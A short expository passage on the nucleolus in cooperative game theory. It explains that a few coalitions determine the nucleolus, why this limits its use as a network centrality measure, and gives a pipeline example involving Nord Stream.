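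The nucleolus also uses very little of the information in a game. Iñarra and colleagues cite a result by Reijnierse and Potters that, in a game with n players, some collection of at most 2(n − 1) coalitions is enough to determine it. With 20 players, that is at most 38 coalitions out of about a million. This is an advantage for a stable division, because only the most pressing demands matter. But people build centrality measures from games to account for how a node performs in many different groups, and its performance in most of them can change without affecting any nucleolus score. In the seven-country pipeline model, for example, Nord Stream has no effect on the nucleolus.
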